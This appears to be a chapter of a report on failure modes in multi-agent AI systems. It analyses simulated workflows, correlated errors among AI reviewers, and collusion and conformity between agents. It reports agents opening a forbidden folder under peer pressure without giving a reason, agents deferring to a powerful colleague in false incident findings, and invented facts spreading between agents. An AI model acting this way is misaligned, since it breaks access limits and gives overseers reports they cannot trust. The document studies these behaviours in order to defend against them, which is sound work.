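In the discount workflow, a customer wants 18% off a renewal. A finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to support it. The pricing committee, which would have to approve the discount, has not heard of the request. One agent summarises the meeting from a transcript that no other agent has. Other agents turn the summary into a customer record, a forecast and a draft email, and a sales agent decides whether to send the email.

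The facts of the offer stayed accurate through this process much more often than its status did. Errors about what the discount covered appeared in at most 3.3% of the documents at any stage, but 137 of 146 first summaries left out the manager's hedge. The first error in the decision status occurred most often in the customer record (41 runs). The record's status field had four possible values, and none of them meant that one manager liked the idea but nobody had asked the committee.

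In 50 runs the customer record and the deal summary contradicted each other. The agent that had to merge them chose the more committal version in 41 runs and the more cautious one in nine, and never pointed out the contradiction. With a rule to prefer the more cautious version, 5 of 30 runs ended with a misleading email, compared with 9 of 30 without it, and the agents sent just as many emails. Thirty runs are too few to prove that the rule works, but it is very easy to add.

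In 60 of the 96 runs with a status error, later agents corrected or stopped the error before it reached the customer. In 35 of those 60, the sales agent caught it when deciding whether to send the email. A company that looked only at its outgoing emails would not notice how much it depended on that agent.

### Work routed to the wrong reviewer

The contract workflow begins when a purchasing agent needs a $180,000-a-year software contract reviewed within 12 hours. It chooses among a legal, a commercial and a general reviewer based on their own claims about skill and speed. Only the legal reviewer can open the company's policies. The contract's clause on where the supplier may process data looks harmless but conflicts with one of those policies.

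The legal reviewer caught the clause in 84.1% of its reviews but received 37.9% of the work. The generalist caught it in 35.4% of its reviews and received 57.1% of the work. On average, the generalist's ratings of itself were close to its measured performance, so overconfidence seems unlikely to be the main explanation. The purchasing agent's deadline mattered more, because the legal reviewer realistically estimated that it would need several days. When Ma and colleagues relaxed the deadline, misrouting fell from 23 of 30 runs to 6 of 30.

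Most misrouted reviews did not end in a bad contract. The failure continued through approval in only six of the 240 runs. In the others, the reviewer found the clause, the summary kept some warning, or the approving agent stopped the contract. The reviewer's identity reached the approving agent in only nine runs, because the summary template had no field for it. Without it, the agent couldn't tell a legal reviewer's opinion from a generalist's.

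The invented insurer avoids this problem by sending every claim to the same three reviewers. The problem would arise if someone later added a step that picked reviewers by speed or stated confidence.

### What the simulations allow one to infer

All ten models failed at least once in each of these four workflows, even though nobody had planted malicious instructions. This is good evidence that capable models do not reliably make up for a missing control. An analyst who finds a rule that no software enforces should assume that the agents will sometimes break it.

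The percentages are much harder to use, because Ma and colleagues built the workflows so that the failures could occur. In the credits workflow, for example, the software blocked messages in which agents told each other about earlier payments, and in the delegation workflow it didn't pass on the requester's permissions. They also reused one contract and one discount scenario throughout. The intervals in the table show how much the results might change if someone reran the same situations. Even for that they may be too narrow, because their calculation assumes that runs of the same model are independent. The intervals can't show how often a particular insurer would exceed its cap.

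Comparisons between models are even weaker. In the credits workflow, each model had six runs. GPT-5.6 Terra broke the cap in two and Kimi K2.6 in all six. The 95% intervals, calculated as in the table, are 10% to 70% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 61% to 100% for Kimi K2.6, so they overlap.

No model was safest in every workflow. Llama 3.3 70B leaked restricted data in only one of nine runs but misrouted 21 of 24 contracts. GPT-5.6 Terra misrouted the fewest contracts, four of 24, but leaked data in six of nine runs. Grok 4.3 misstated the discount's status in only one of 15 runs but leaked data in nine of nine. Some of this variation is noise, so Ma and colleagues simulated how well the rankings from two workflows would agree if the true order of models were the same in both. For all ten pairs of workflows, the real agreement was below the typical simulated value. A good result in one workflow is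 therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe in another.

### Searching for rules that nothing enforces

All four workflows lack what the insurer lacks for its yearly cap: a component with both the data to check the rule and the power to enforce it. An analyst can look for such gaps without running any agents. For each system-wide rule:

1. List every fact needed to decide whether the next action would break the rule, including the rule itself.
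2. Note where each fact is at the moment of action.
3. Ask which component has all of these facts and can also stop the action before it takes effect.
4. If there is one, look for other routes to the same effect that bypass it.

| Rule | Facts needed | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company: credits stay within $40 a quarter | The cap, the total so far, the new amount | The handbook, the ledger and the paying agent |
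| Simulated company: requesters get only permitted data | The requester's identity, the permitted fields, the answer | The first two behind a tool that nobody used for this, the answer with the specialist |
| Simulated company: emails state the true status of a discount | The committee's decision, the text of the email | The committee and the sales agent |
| Simulated company: a qualified reviewer checks the contract | The policies involved, each reviewer's real access and skill | The policies with the legal reviewer, and no verified list of access and skill |
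| Invented insurer: payments stay within $10,000 a year | The cap, the total so far, the new amount | The company policy, the payment record and the paying agent |

In every row, the rule depends on an agent choosing to collect the missing facts, and the simulated agents rarely did.

The facts a check needs can also arrive too late. If the insurer's payment record updates overnight, a check against it at noon misses everything paid that morning. The analyst should record how old each fact may be when the check uses it.

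### Remedies and what each leaves

A shared ledger is the direct remedy when agents' separate limits add up to more than the cap. Before any agent pays, software adds the amount to the claimant's total for the year and refuses the payment if the result exceeds the cap. The software must check the total and reserve the amount in a single step, before it releases the money. Otherwise, if a claimant has received $5,000 and the complaints and goodwill agents consult the ledger at the same moment, both can find room for another $5,000 and pay it, bringing the total to $15,000 again.

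A ledger can undercount what a claimant has received. A claimant with two customer numbers has two totals, and a cheque that a member of staff sends by hand may appear in neither. The cap is also first come, first served, so if complaints and goodwill payments have used up the $10,000, the software will refuse a valid claim. The insurer must decide whether claims take priority. Agents may also try to get round a refusal. After Ma and colleagues added such a check to their simulated company, totals stayed within the cap, but some requests that the finance agent had rejected went through under another agent's authority.

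Ready-made products may not solve this. Surapani and colleagues name limits on totals and enforcement at the moment of action as the main gaps in existing authorisation methods.

The usual advice for preventing the confused deputy problem is to narrow permissions at each delegation. *DelegateGuard* (2026) traces the problem to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it longer than they should. In Alex's case, software would attach Alex's identity and the list of six permitted fields to the question, and the specialist's access would end when the task did. *Delegation Without Trust* adds that each agent's authority should be cryptographically traceable to a permission that a human gave.

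The list helps only if software applies it to the data. If the specialist still reads the full record and writes the answer itself, the list is one more instruction it may not follow. Somebody also has to decide what each task needs, and a list that is too short stops legitimate work. Narrower permissions do not reduce R2, because the insurer's three paying agents already have only the permission their jobs require.

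Permissions can also go out of date while a task is running. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. Suppose an insurer approves a claim on Monday, with payment due on Wednesday, but suspends it on Tuesday because of suspected fraud. A payment agent that relies on Monday's approval will pay anyway, unless it has to check again first. The second check establishes whether the agent may pay now, not whether the claim is true. It also has to consult the ledger, because if it examines only the single payment, it will miss payments that are permitted individually but break a rule together, as the $5,000 limit does.

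Structured handoffs, which use fixed fields instead of prose, work best against missing information. An agent that finds an empty field can stop and ask. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging what the receiving agent inferred from a message, so that investigators can trace the source of an invented detail. Fields are less useful against false information. When Ma and colleagues added fields about approval to the customer record, 12 of 30 runs ended with a misleading email, compared with 9 of 30 with the simpler record. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. The agents also consulted the approver less often than in any other condition. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents can mistake a completed approval field for an actual approval.

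A safer design copies the status from the approver's record, so no agent along the way can fill it in. That protects the insurer against an agent that writes "approved" too early. It would not help with R3, where the wrong date arrives in the correct field, from the expected source.

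## Errors that several agents share

The insurer estimates that 28 bad claims a year get past the vote, assuming that its reviewers' misses are independent. If the reviewers tend to misjudge the same claims (R1), the actual number is likely to be higher.

### What a vote guarantees

Engineers designed voting systems for unreliable computers long before language models existed. The hardest case is a Byzantine fault, in which a faulty computer may do anything, including sending different messages to different computers. A Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol lets the other computers agree on a single decision despite f faulty ones, as long as the group has at least 3f + 1 computers in total.

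The formula comes from counting the members that any two winning votes share. In a group of 3f + 1 members, at most f of them faulty, a decision takes 2f + 1 votes, so the working members can decide without the faulty ones. Any two sets of 2f + 1 voters share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members. At most f of those are faulty, so at least one works properly and will not back two conflicting decisions. Tolerating one faulty member therefore requires a group of four.

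All this secures agreement, but it doesn't make the decision correct. For that, conventional systems rely on the assumption that every working member correctly applies the same fixed test to a proposal. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, point out that this assumption fails when the members are language models exercising judgement. In their example, an operator asks to expand a service account from read-only access to write access over live systems. Several AI validators inspect the same request and the same evidence. Each one identifies itself correctly, answers in time and signs the right message, and enough of them approve. The protocol has worked as designed, but the approved change breaks a rule that keeps two parts of the infrastructure separate.

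He and Yu call such a misjudgement an epistemic fault and count it separately from Byzantine faults. "Honest" in their title means only that a member follows the protocol. If up to f members are Byzantine and up to e honest members may endorse the same wrong action, approval is a safeguard only if it takes more than f + e votes. When a claim fools all three of the insurer's reviewers, f is 0 and e is 3, so even requiring a unanimous vote would not stop the claim. Adding members helps only if e grows more slowly than the group. He and Yu argue that builders have to measure this, because they can't tell from a list of different models, prompts or providers.

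### The lesson of N-version programming

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write separate programs from one specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on a million randomly generated cases.

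Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed together, which would almost never happen in a million tests if programs with such low failure rates failed independently. The embedded-systems writer Ganssle quotes the conclusion that, for this particular problem, independence can be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

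Knight and Leveson had suspected this, because people tend to make mistakes on the same parts of a difficult problem even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. There is less reason to expect independence from the insurer's reviewers, which share a base model and a prompt, than from the students, who shared a specification but no code. Whether separate versions fail independently has become a practical question again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

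The experiment doesn't show that redundancy is useless. It shows that one cannot calculate its benefit by multiplying failure rates.

### Correlation and effective votes

To say how far a group falls short of independence, an analyst can start with the correlation ρ between two reviewers' misses. If each reviewer misses a share p of the bad claims, then

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

If two reviewers each miss a share p of the claims, the share they both miss is p² when their misses are independent (correlation ρ = 0) and p when they always miss the same claims (ρ = 1).

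Correlation limits how much information additional votes carry. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, take the formula from survey sampling, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. The average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Asking how many independent votes would have the same variance gives the effective number of votes:

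effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand reviewers carry no more information than two independent ones.

The effective number summarizes a group's redundancy well, but an analyst cannot use it in the usual voting formula to get an error rate. Two groups with the same pairwise correlation can vote wrongly at different rates, because that correlation doesn't determine how often three or more members fail at once.

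### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually describe shared failures by their cause. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes a common-cause failure as an event in which several failures result from a shared cause. Such an event can undo the benefit of redundancy, as when a flood disables both the main pump and the backup pump. The nuclear industry has done the most to develop methods for dealing with these failures, beginning with a guideline in 1975.

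The beta factor is the share of one component's failures that come from a cause common to all the redundant components. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the model assumes that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs. This assumption is deliberately crude.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to AI reviewers. Let γ be the probability that a shared cause makes all the reviewers miss a given fault, and q the probability that a reviewer misses it for reasons of its own when no shared cause is present. Then

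p = γ + (1 − γ)q, and the beta factor is β = γ/p.

If a fault is caught whenever at least one of k reviewers notices it, it escapes with probability γ + (1 − γ)q^k. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but leaves γ unchanged. The correlation ρ and the beta factor β both describe shared error, and in this model ρ = β(1 − q), so they are nearly equal when reviewers have few misses of their own.

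### The insurer's vote, corrected

The invented insurer now mixes 500 claims it knows to be bad into the normal stream and records what each reviewer does. Each reviewer misses about 50, which confirms the 10% miss rate in the design document, and all three miss the same 20 claims.

1. Independent reviewers would all miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the claims, or half a claim in 500. The insurer found 20, so practically all of these have a shared cause.
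2. Of one reviewer's 50 misses, 20 are shared. The beta factor is 20/50 = 0.4.
3. As a share of all bad claims, the shared misses are 20/500 = 4%. The other 30 misses, or 6%, are the reviewer's own.
4. If no shared cause is present, at least two of the three reviewers miss a claim with probability 3 × 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.06 = 1.04%.
5. A bad claim therefore wins the vote with probability 4% + 96% × 1.04% = 5.0%.

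That is 50 bad claims a year instead of 28. (Step 4 uses a common approximation that puts each reviewer's total miss rate slightly under 10%. Fitting the 10% exactly gives 5.1%.) If the monitor still catches 80% of the bad claims, ten wrong payments remain, and the estimate rises from $28,000 to $50,000 a year.

By the formulas above, the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.94, or about 0.38. The three reviewers count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.38) = 1.7 effective votes, and adding more similar reviewers could not raise that above about 2.6.

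A manager who sees the new figure may want more reviewers. Repeating steps 4 and 5 for larger groups shows how little that would buy:

| Reviewers, and misses needed for a bad claim to win | Bad claims that win, if misses are independent | Bad claims that win, with a beta factor of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reviewer, 1 miss | 10% | 10% |
| 3 reviewers, 2 misses | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 5 reviewers, 3 misses | 0.9% | 4.2% |
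| 9 reviewers, 5 misses | 0.1% | 4.0% |

The existing vote is still worth having, because it halves the misses of a single reviewer. Adding a fourth and fifth reviewer would stop only eight more bad claims a year, and adding more after that would stop almost none. Requiring all three reviewers to approve would also lower the miss rate to 4.0% at no extra running cost, but a single mistaken objection would then block an honest claim.

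The 5.0% figure assumes that a shared cause makes every reviewer miss the same claim. Suppose instead that one bad claim in ten is difficult, and that each reviewer independently misses 73% of the difficult claims and 3% of the rest. Each reviewer would still miss 10% overall, and all three would still miss about 20 of the 500 planted claims. But at least two would miss 8.4%, because two reviewers would often miss a difficult claim that the third catches. The insurer can distinguish the two cases by counting the planted claims that at least two reviewers missed. The beta-factor model predicts about 25, and the alternative predicts about 42. The example assumes that the count was near 25 and ignores how much chance can affect the count in a single test.

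When a direct count of lost votes is available, it should take precedence over the model. The model is useful for questions the test didn't cover, such as what five reviewers would do.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The insurer's beta factor is invented, but there is evidence that real models share errors. The broadest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the second, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

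Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. That frequency is what counts for a yes-or-no verdict, since two reviewers that both miss a bad claim have given the same wrong answer. Still, the survey is good evidence that models share misconceptions. It also found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers, which is a concern for anyone buying better models.

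They also simulated hiring, a task closer to claims handling. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed their top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked people at random, it would have been 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20). Part of this gap is legitimate, because 20 competent recruiters would also agree that some applications were weak.

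In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were right only 90.9% of the time.

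To check whether the models had merely shared a reasonable reading of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently, Kohli compared items on which the human judges had disagreed to a similar degree. Difficulty, as measured by this disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall on this dataset and at most about a third on the two others he tried, which gave 2.4 and 2.5 effective votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the nine verdicts, such as giving more weight to accurate models, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real vote and an independent one.

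A panel can have few effective votes and still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges for labelling products in online shops, made by combining different models and prompts. By the same formula, it had about 2.6 effective votes, yet it did better than any single judge.

### When every model is wrong

Agents can all be wrong about the same claim even when the correlation between any two agents' errors is small. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Two statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% and 2.3% of the problems.

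Chen writes this all-wrong rate as β, but it is not the beta factor. At the insurer, the all-wrong rate is 4% of bad claims, while the beta factor is 40% of one reviewer's misses.

The all-wrong rate limits the accuracy of a vote, or of any other method that picks one of the models' answers, because no such method can be right when every model is wrong. Chen proves that with three or more models, this rate cannot be calculated from data on pairs. For example, if each pair of the insurer's reviewers has 22 of the 500 planted claims that both miss, all three reviewers may be missing the same 22, or each pair may be missing a separate 22 that the third catches. Chen's shortfall was absent for two models and grew with the size of the group, so it should be a bigger concern for a system with dozens of agents than for one with three.

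The test format also affected the result. When Chen gave the models 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, every model got the same ten questions wrong. In a large group, some model will usually guess the right option, so an insurer that tests its reviewers with multiple-choice questions could miss the errors they share.

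When every model gets a question wrong, the cause may lie more in the question than in the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the hardest ones. Of the five that every model missed, one depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one involved a disputed legal doctrine. Similarly, if an insurance claim file lacks the page that proves the claim is bad, every reviewing agent will approve it, whatever model it uses.

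A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together, but this is only part of the explanation. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat that average by almost ten points. It lost to the best model partly because some models scored below 60% and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The result supports using the best model alone if one knows which it is. The insurer has no better reviewer to choose, because its reviewers all miss 10%.

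### What mixing models buys

The obvious remedy for a shared base model is to give each reviewer a different one. Repeated runs of a single model are a weak form of redundancy. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, ran each of 13 fairly small models in teams of up to 30 copies. As the teams grew, the chance that at least one copy had the right answer to a school mathematics problem rose from 34% to 54%, but the accuracy of the team's vote barely improved. Voting over many copies selects the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

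A group of different models is more accurate than a group of copies of one model if the different models are about equally accurate. Chen took a set of similarly accurate models and compared three answers from the best one with one answer from each of three models in the set. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.80, which made their three answers equivalent to 1.2 independent votes. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, equivalent to 1.6 votes. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. On a set of mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more strongly correlated (0.59), the advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been chance.

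Mixing models of unequal accuracy can make their vote less accurate. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, and on average a group's vote was less accurate than its best member, by ten points on hard questions. Suppose the insurer keeps one reviewer that misses 10% of bad claims and replaces the other two with models that each miss 20%. Even if all three are independent, the probability that the vote approves a bad claim is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 7.2%, compared with 5.0% for the original three correlated reviewers.

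Using models from different families does not make their errors fully independent. *SynthAVE* found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In one of Chen's two comparisons, the difference was smaller, 0.40 against 0.38. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. On the Colombian questions, the models' answers grouped more by ability than by company.

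Vendors train on much of the same text, and some build on one another's models. The same inputs would be hard even for models with nothing in common, as they were for Knight and Leveson's students. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat their model, in which correlation falls to zero once reviewers share no components, as an upper limit on what separating reviewers can achieve.

The insurer's reviewers share more than their models. A new vendor's model would still read the same ambiguous prompt and the same text from the same document tool. The insurer should therefore first read the 20 claims that all three reviewers missed and look for what they have in common. If many of them involve one unclear sentence in the prompt, rewriting that sentence is cheaper than signing two new contracts. The insurer can then change one component at a time and run the planted claims again.

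Mixing models may still bring only a modest gain. Suppose it halves the shared misses, from 4% to 2%, while each reviewer still misses about 10% overall. Each reviewer's separate misses then rise to about 8%, and these sometimes coincide by chance. Repeating the earlier calculation with these rates gives 3.8%, or 38 bad claims a year instead of 50.

Mixing models seems to help more when agents estimate a quantity than when they choose between answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging rough numerical estimates from copies of one model reduced the error by only about 6%, because the copies tended to be wrong in the same direction. A team of five different models did better than any of its members. An insurer might therefore benefit from using several models to estimate repair costs, even if doing so would not improve its approval vote.

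### Disagreement as a warning

Many systems send a case to a person only when the agents disagree. This catches errors that a single agent makes, but when all the agents make the same error, the vote is unanimous and no person sees the case. Of the 50 bad claims that get past the insurer's reviewers each year, about 40 have three approvals and 10 have two. A person who read every split vote and never made a mistake would stop only those 10.

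Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates when to check close votes and when to check unanimous ones, without testing real agents. When nine voters each err independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. That rises to 11.57% if a shared failure affects 10% of cases and makes each voter err 80% of the time in them.

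A verifier who can check about a quarter of the cases does best by checking the close votes, which reduces the error to 7.9%. But if voters err 90% of the time during a shared failure, checking the close votes leaves an error of 10.0%, slightly worse than the 9.4% left by checking cases at random. The best policy then checks the unanimous votes first, 24% of which are wrong, and leaves an error of 6.7%. A fairly small change in how misleading the shared evidence is therefore changes the best policy. Few organisations could estimate in advance how misleading it is, but they can find out by checking a random sample of each kind of vote.

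The insurer can't realistically check every unanimous approval, because most of its 99,000 good claims presumably get one. It could check a sample, or the types of claim that fooled all three reviewers in the test.

When agents disagree, there are better methods than counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that finds the step where the agents' reasoning first diverges and has another model compare the evidence on each side. In tests with small models, this was about three percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. On one set of school mathematics problems, it chose the right answer in 65% of the cases where only a minority of agents had it. But like the person who reads split votes, it cannot correct a mistake that no agent disputes.

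### Checks of a different kind

Adding similar reviewers to a vote cannot lower its error rate below the level set by the misses they share, but adding a check that works differently can. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that a single reviewer sharing nothing with the others can do better than an unlimited number of similar ones. In the insurer's case, two more reviewers would lower the share of bad claims that pass the vote from 5.0% to 4.2%. A different check would achieve as much by catching about one in six of the bad claims the reviewers pass, and catching half of them would lower the share to 2.5%.

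A mediocre check can be more useful than an excellent reviewer of the same type as the voting agents, if the check misses different bad claims than the agents do. The figure to measure is its catch rate on bad claims that have already won the vote. Its catch rate on bad claims in general may be much higher and is of little use here.

| Kind of check | Suitable for | How it could still fail along with the reviewers |
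|---|---|---|
| A rule in ordinary software | Facts that a program can compare, such as whether the damage happened before the policy began | It compares a date that the document tool misread |
| An outside record | Facts that somebody else has recorded, such as whether there was a storm that day | It looks up the wrong day, or the record is incomplete |
| A person | Claims that fit no rule, or that need a phone call | The person reads the agents' summary instead of the documents |

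A rule should come first wherever one is possible, because it is practical to run on all 100,000 claims and gives the same answer every time. However, most of the judgement in a claim cannot be written as a rule, and a slightly wrong rule will be wrong on every claim it applies to.

People are the most flexible check, but also the scarcest, and they can make some of the same mistakes as language models. A well-forged invoice, for example, may fool both. To benefit from the different way a person works, the insurer has to show them the original documents, and preferably ask for their view before they see the three approvals. Using another language model as a checker also requires caution, because a monitor built on the reviewers' base model may overlook the same claims they missed.

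R3, the misread invoice, shows that an independent check may need data that hasn't passed through the tool that made the error. Three reviewers from three vendors would all receive the wrong damage date from the document tool, and so would a rule that compares that date with the start of the policy. If the claimant also types the damage date into the claim form, without the tool's involvement, software can compare the two dates and send any mismatch to a person. If the claimant is lying about the date, the insurer needs a third source.

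## Copying and collusion between agents

The insurer found 20 planted claims that all three reviewers missed, and treated them as errors with a shared cause. But the reviewers were working in the normal stream, where each could read the customer file, including anything other agents had written there. They may have approved some of the claims because another reviewer had. That would be an instance of R4, agents coming to favour approval together, and it needs a different remedy because rewriting an unclear prompt would not stop it.

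### Four ways to reach the same verdict

Suppose all three reviewers approve a forged repair invoice. Apart from a shared error, there are four possible explanations:

- Conformity. A reviewer had doubts but approves after seeing another's approval, although it has learned nothing new about the claim.
- Spread of a false fact. An agent once wrote "garage confirmed the invoice" in the customer file, but nobody had phoned the garage. The reviewers rely on the note, and approving would be reasonable if it were true.
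- Tacit coordination. The reviewers never discuss the matter, but each adapts to how the others have voted before, until none of them objects any more.
- Deliberate collusion. The agents exchange messages or divide up work to get claims approved, and their records show that they recognised this was against the rules.

Tacit coordination also counts as collusion when it serves an end that the principals forbid. Reid and colleagues use words such as "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent. "Deliberate" likewise refers here to what the agents' records contain.

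| Explanation | Evidence for it | Change that should end the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | The agents give the same verdicts when they work alone | Better evidence, or a different kind of check |
| Conformity | Verdicts move towards those of peers while the evidence stays the same | Hide the peers' verdicts |
| False fact | The verdicts trace back to one unsupported statement | Remove the statement and everything derived from it |
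| Tacit coordination | An agent's conduct depends on what its partners did earlier | Replace a partner, or hide its past conduct |
| Deliberate collusion | Messages or assignments serve a forbidden end | Cut the channel, and watch for a new one |

Real cases often mix several of these, as the largest incident so far did.

### Deference to a powerful colleague

In the fifth workflow that Ma and colleagues simulated, a company investigates an incident. The true cause is internal, but a co-worker tells the reviewing agents that an outside vendor is to blame. Ma and colleagues varied who made this claim and ran each version 120 times. The official finding falsely blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs (two of 120) when an intern made the claim, and in 20.0% (24 of 120) when a vice-president with power over the reviewer made it. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

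Six of the ten models made this error at least once, and two of them, Grok 4.20 Reasoning and DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 14 of the 24 cases. The average across models is therefore a poor estimate of how often any one system makes the error.

When the vice-president made the claim, the agents opened fewer evidence records, and both their private and public conclusions were wrong more often. A tester who looked only for agents whose public reports differ from their private conclusions would miss much of this effect.

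Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the title from the power, in 48 further runs:

| Who made the claim | With power over the reviewer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 50% of findings wrong | 25% |
| Engineer | 58% | 33% |

The error seems to depend on power and not on the title, but each percentage comes from only 12 runs. Of the 24 matched pairs that differed only in power, 16 had the same outcome in both runs. In seven of the other eight, the error occurred only in the run with power. If power made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

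An analyst can use this result without knowing the exact rate by listing which agents can overrule, reassign or rate a reviewer. To address the problem, Ma and colleagues added an independent check of the evidence before the finding became official. In 20 new runs on one model, no finding falsely blamed the vendor and every report was completed, but an audit found other operational failures in eight of the runs.

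### Following the group

Peers can also influence an agent without having any power over it. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes a 2026 test at the security company Check Point. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder its instructions told it not to open. It could follow those instructions by reporting that it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, it read a board of updates that the researchers had scripted for its ten teammates.

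| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| First series: no pressure | 33% |
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
| One teammate agreed to comply, then reported opening the folder | 48% |
| Main series: no such reversals | 44% |
| Four reversals | 74% |
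| Eight reversals | 98% |

Direct urging made the agent more likely to keep the rule, which it called "categorical" in response to one argument. The teammates who reversed influenced it without asking it to do anything. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. Testers who only try to talk an agent into misconduct could therefore mistake its resistance to persuasion for resistance to peer influence.

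This may not be pure conformity. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind may signal new information. If the agent took the reversals to mean that somebody had lifted the restriction, it was acting on a false belief. A test could separate the two explanations by having the teammates reverse their position while stating that the rule still applies.

The percentages are weak evidence about other systems because Check Point tested one model in one scenario, adjusted so that the agent would start near 50%. Check Point also sells a product for this problem. The more useful finding is that, in more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no reason at all. The researchers could see the influence only by comparing runs that differed in nothing but the teammates' behaviour.

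### False facts that gather support

OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list in the AI Village, and the belief that it existed spread to every agent. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes the team behind the experiment, which attributed the spread to "sycophantic agreement". This suggests some conformity, but an empty file that one agent had created also looked like evidence that the list existed.

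AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes another case from the same experiment. The agents had built a tool and offered it to an organisation called Heifer. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received an explicit rejection from a different representative. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was social proof. The other agents adopted the claim. Opus had understood its own rejection correctly but didn't notice the contradiction.

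A false claim may survive even when some agent holds the evidence that refutes it. An analyst should trace each important statement back to its first source and count sources instead of mentions. If three reviewers cite "garage confirmed the invoice", all from the same note, the insurer has one unverified statement. Ma and colleagues list this among their thirteen risks as false corroboration from shared provenance.

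The natural test is to remove the statement, but the analyst also has to remove its traces, such as the empty file in the AI Village.

### Coordination without a message

Economists know tacit coordination best from pricing. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a week at the competitive price, and $150 a week if both charge more. A shop that undercuts the other earns $220 for one week, after which both return to the competitive price for good. Let δ be the value a shop places on a dollar next week compared with a dollar today. Keeping the price high pays at least as well as undercutting if

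150/(1 − δ) ≥ 220 + 100δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 70/120, or about 0.58. A shop that cares reasonably about the future will keep its price high. The shops need no agreement for this. They need to meet repeatedly, see each other's prices and be able to respond.

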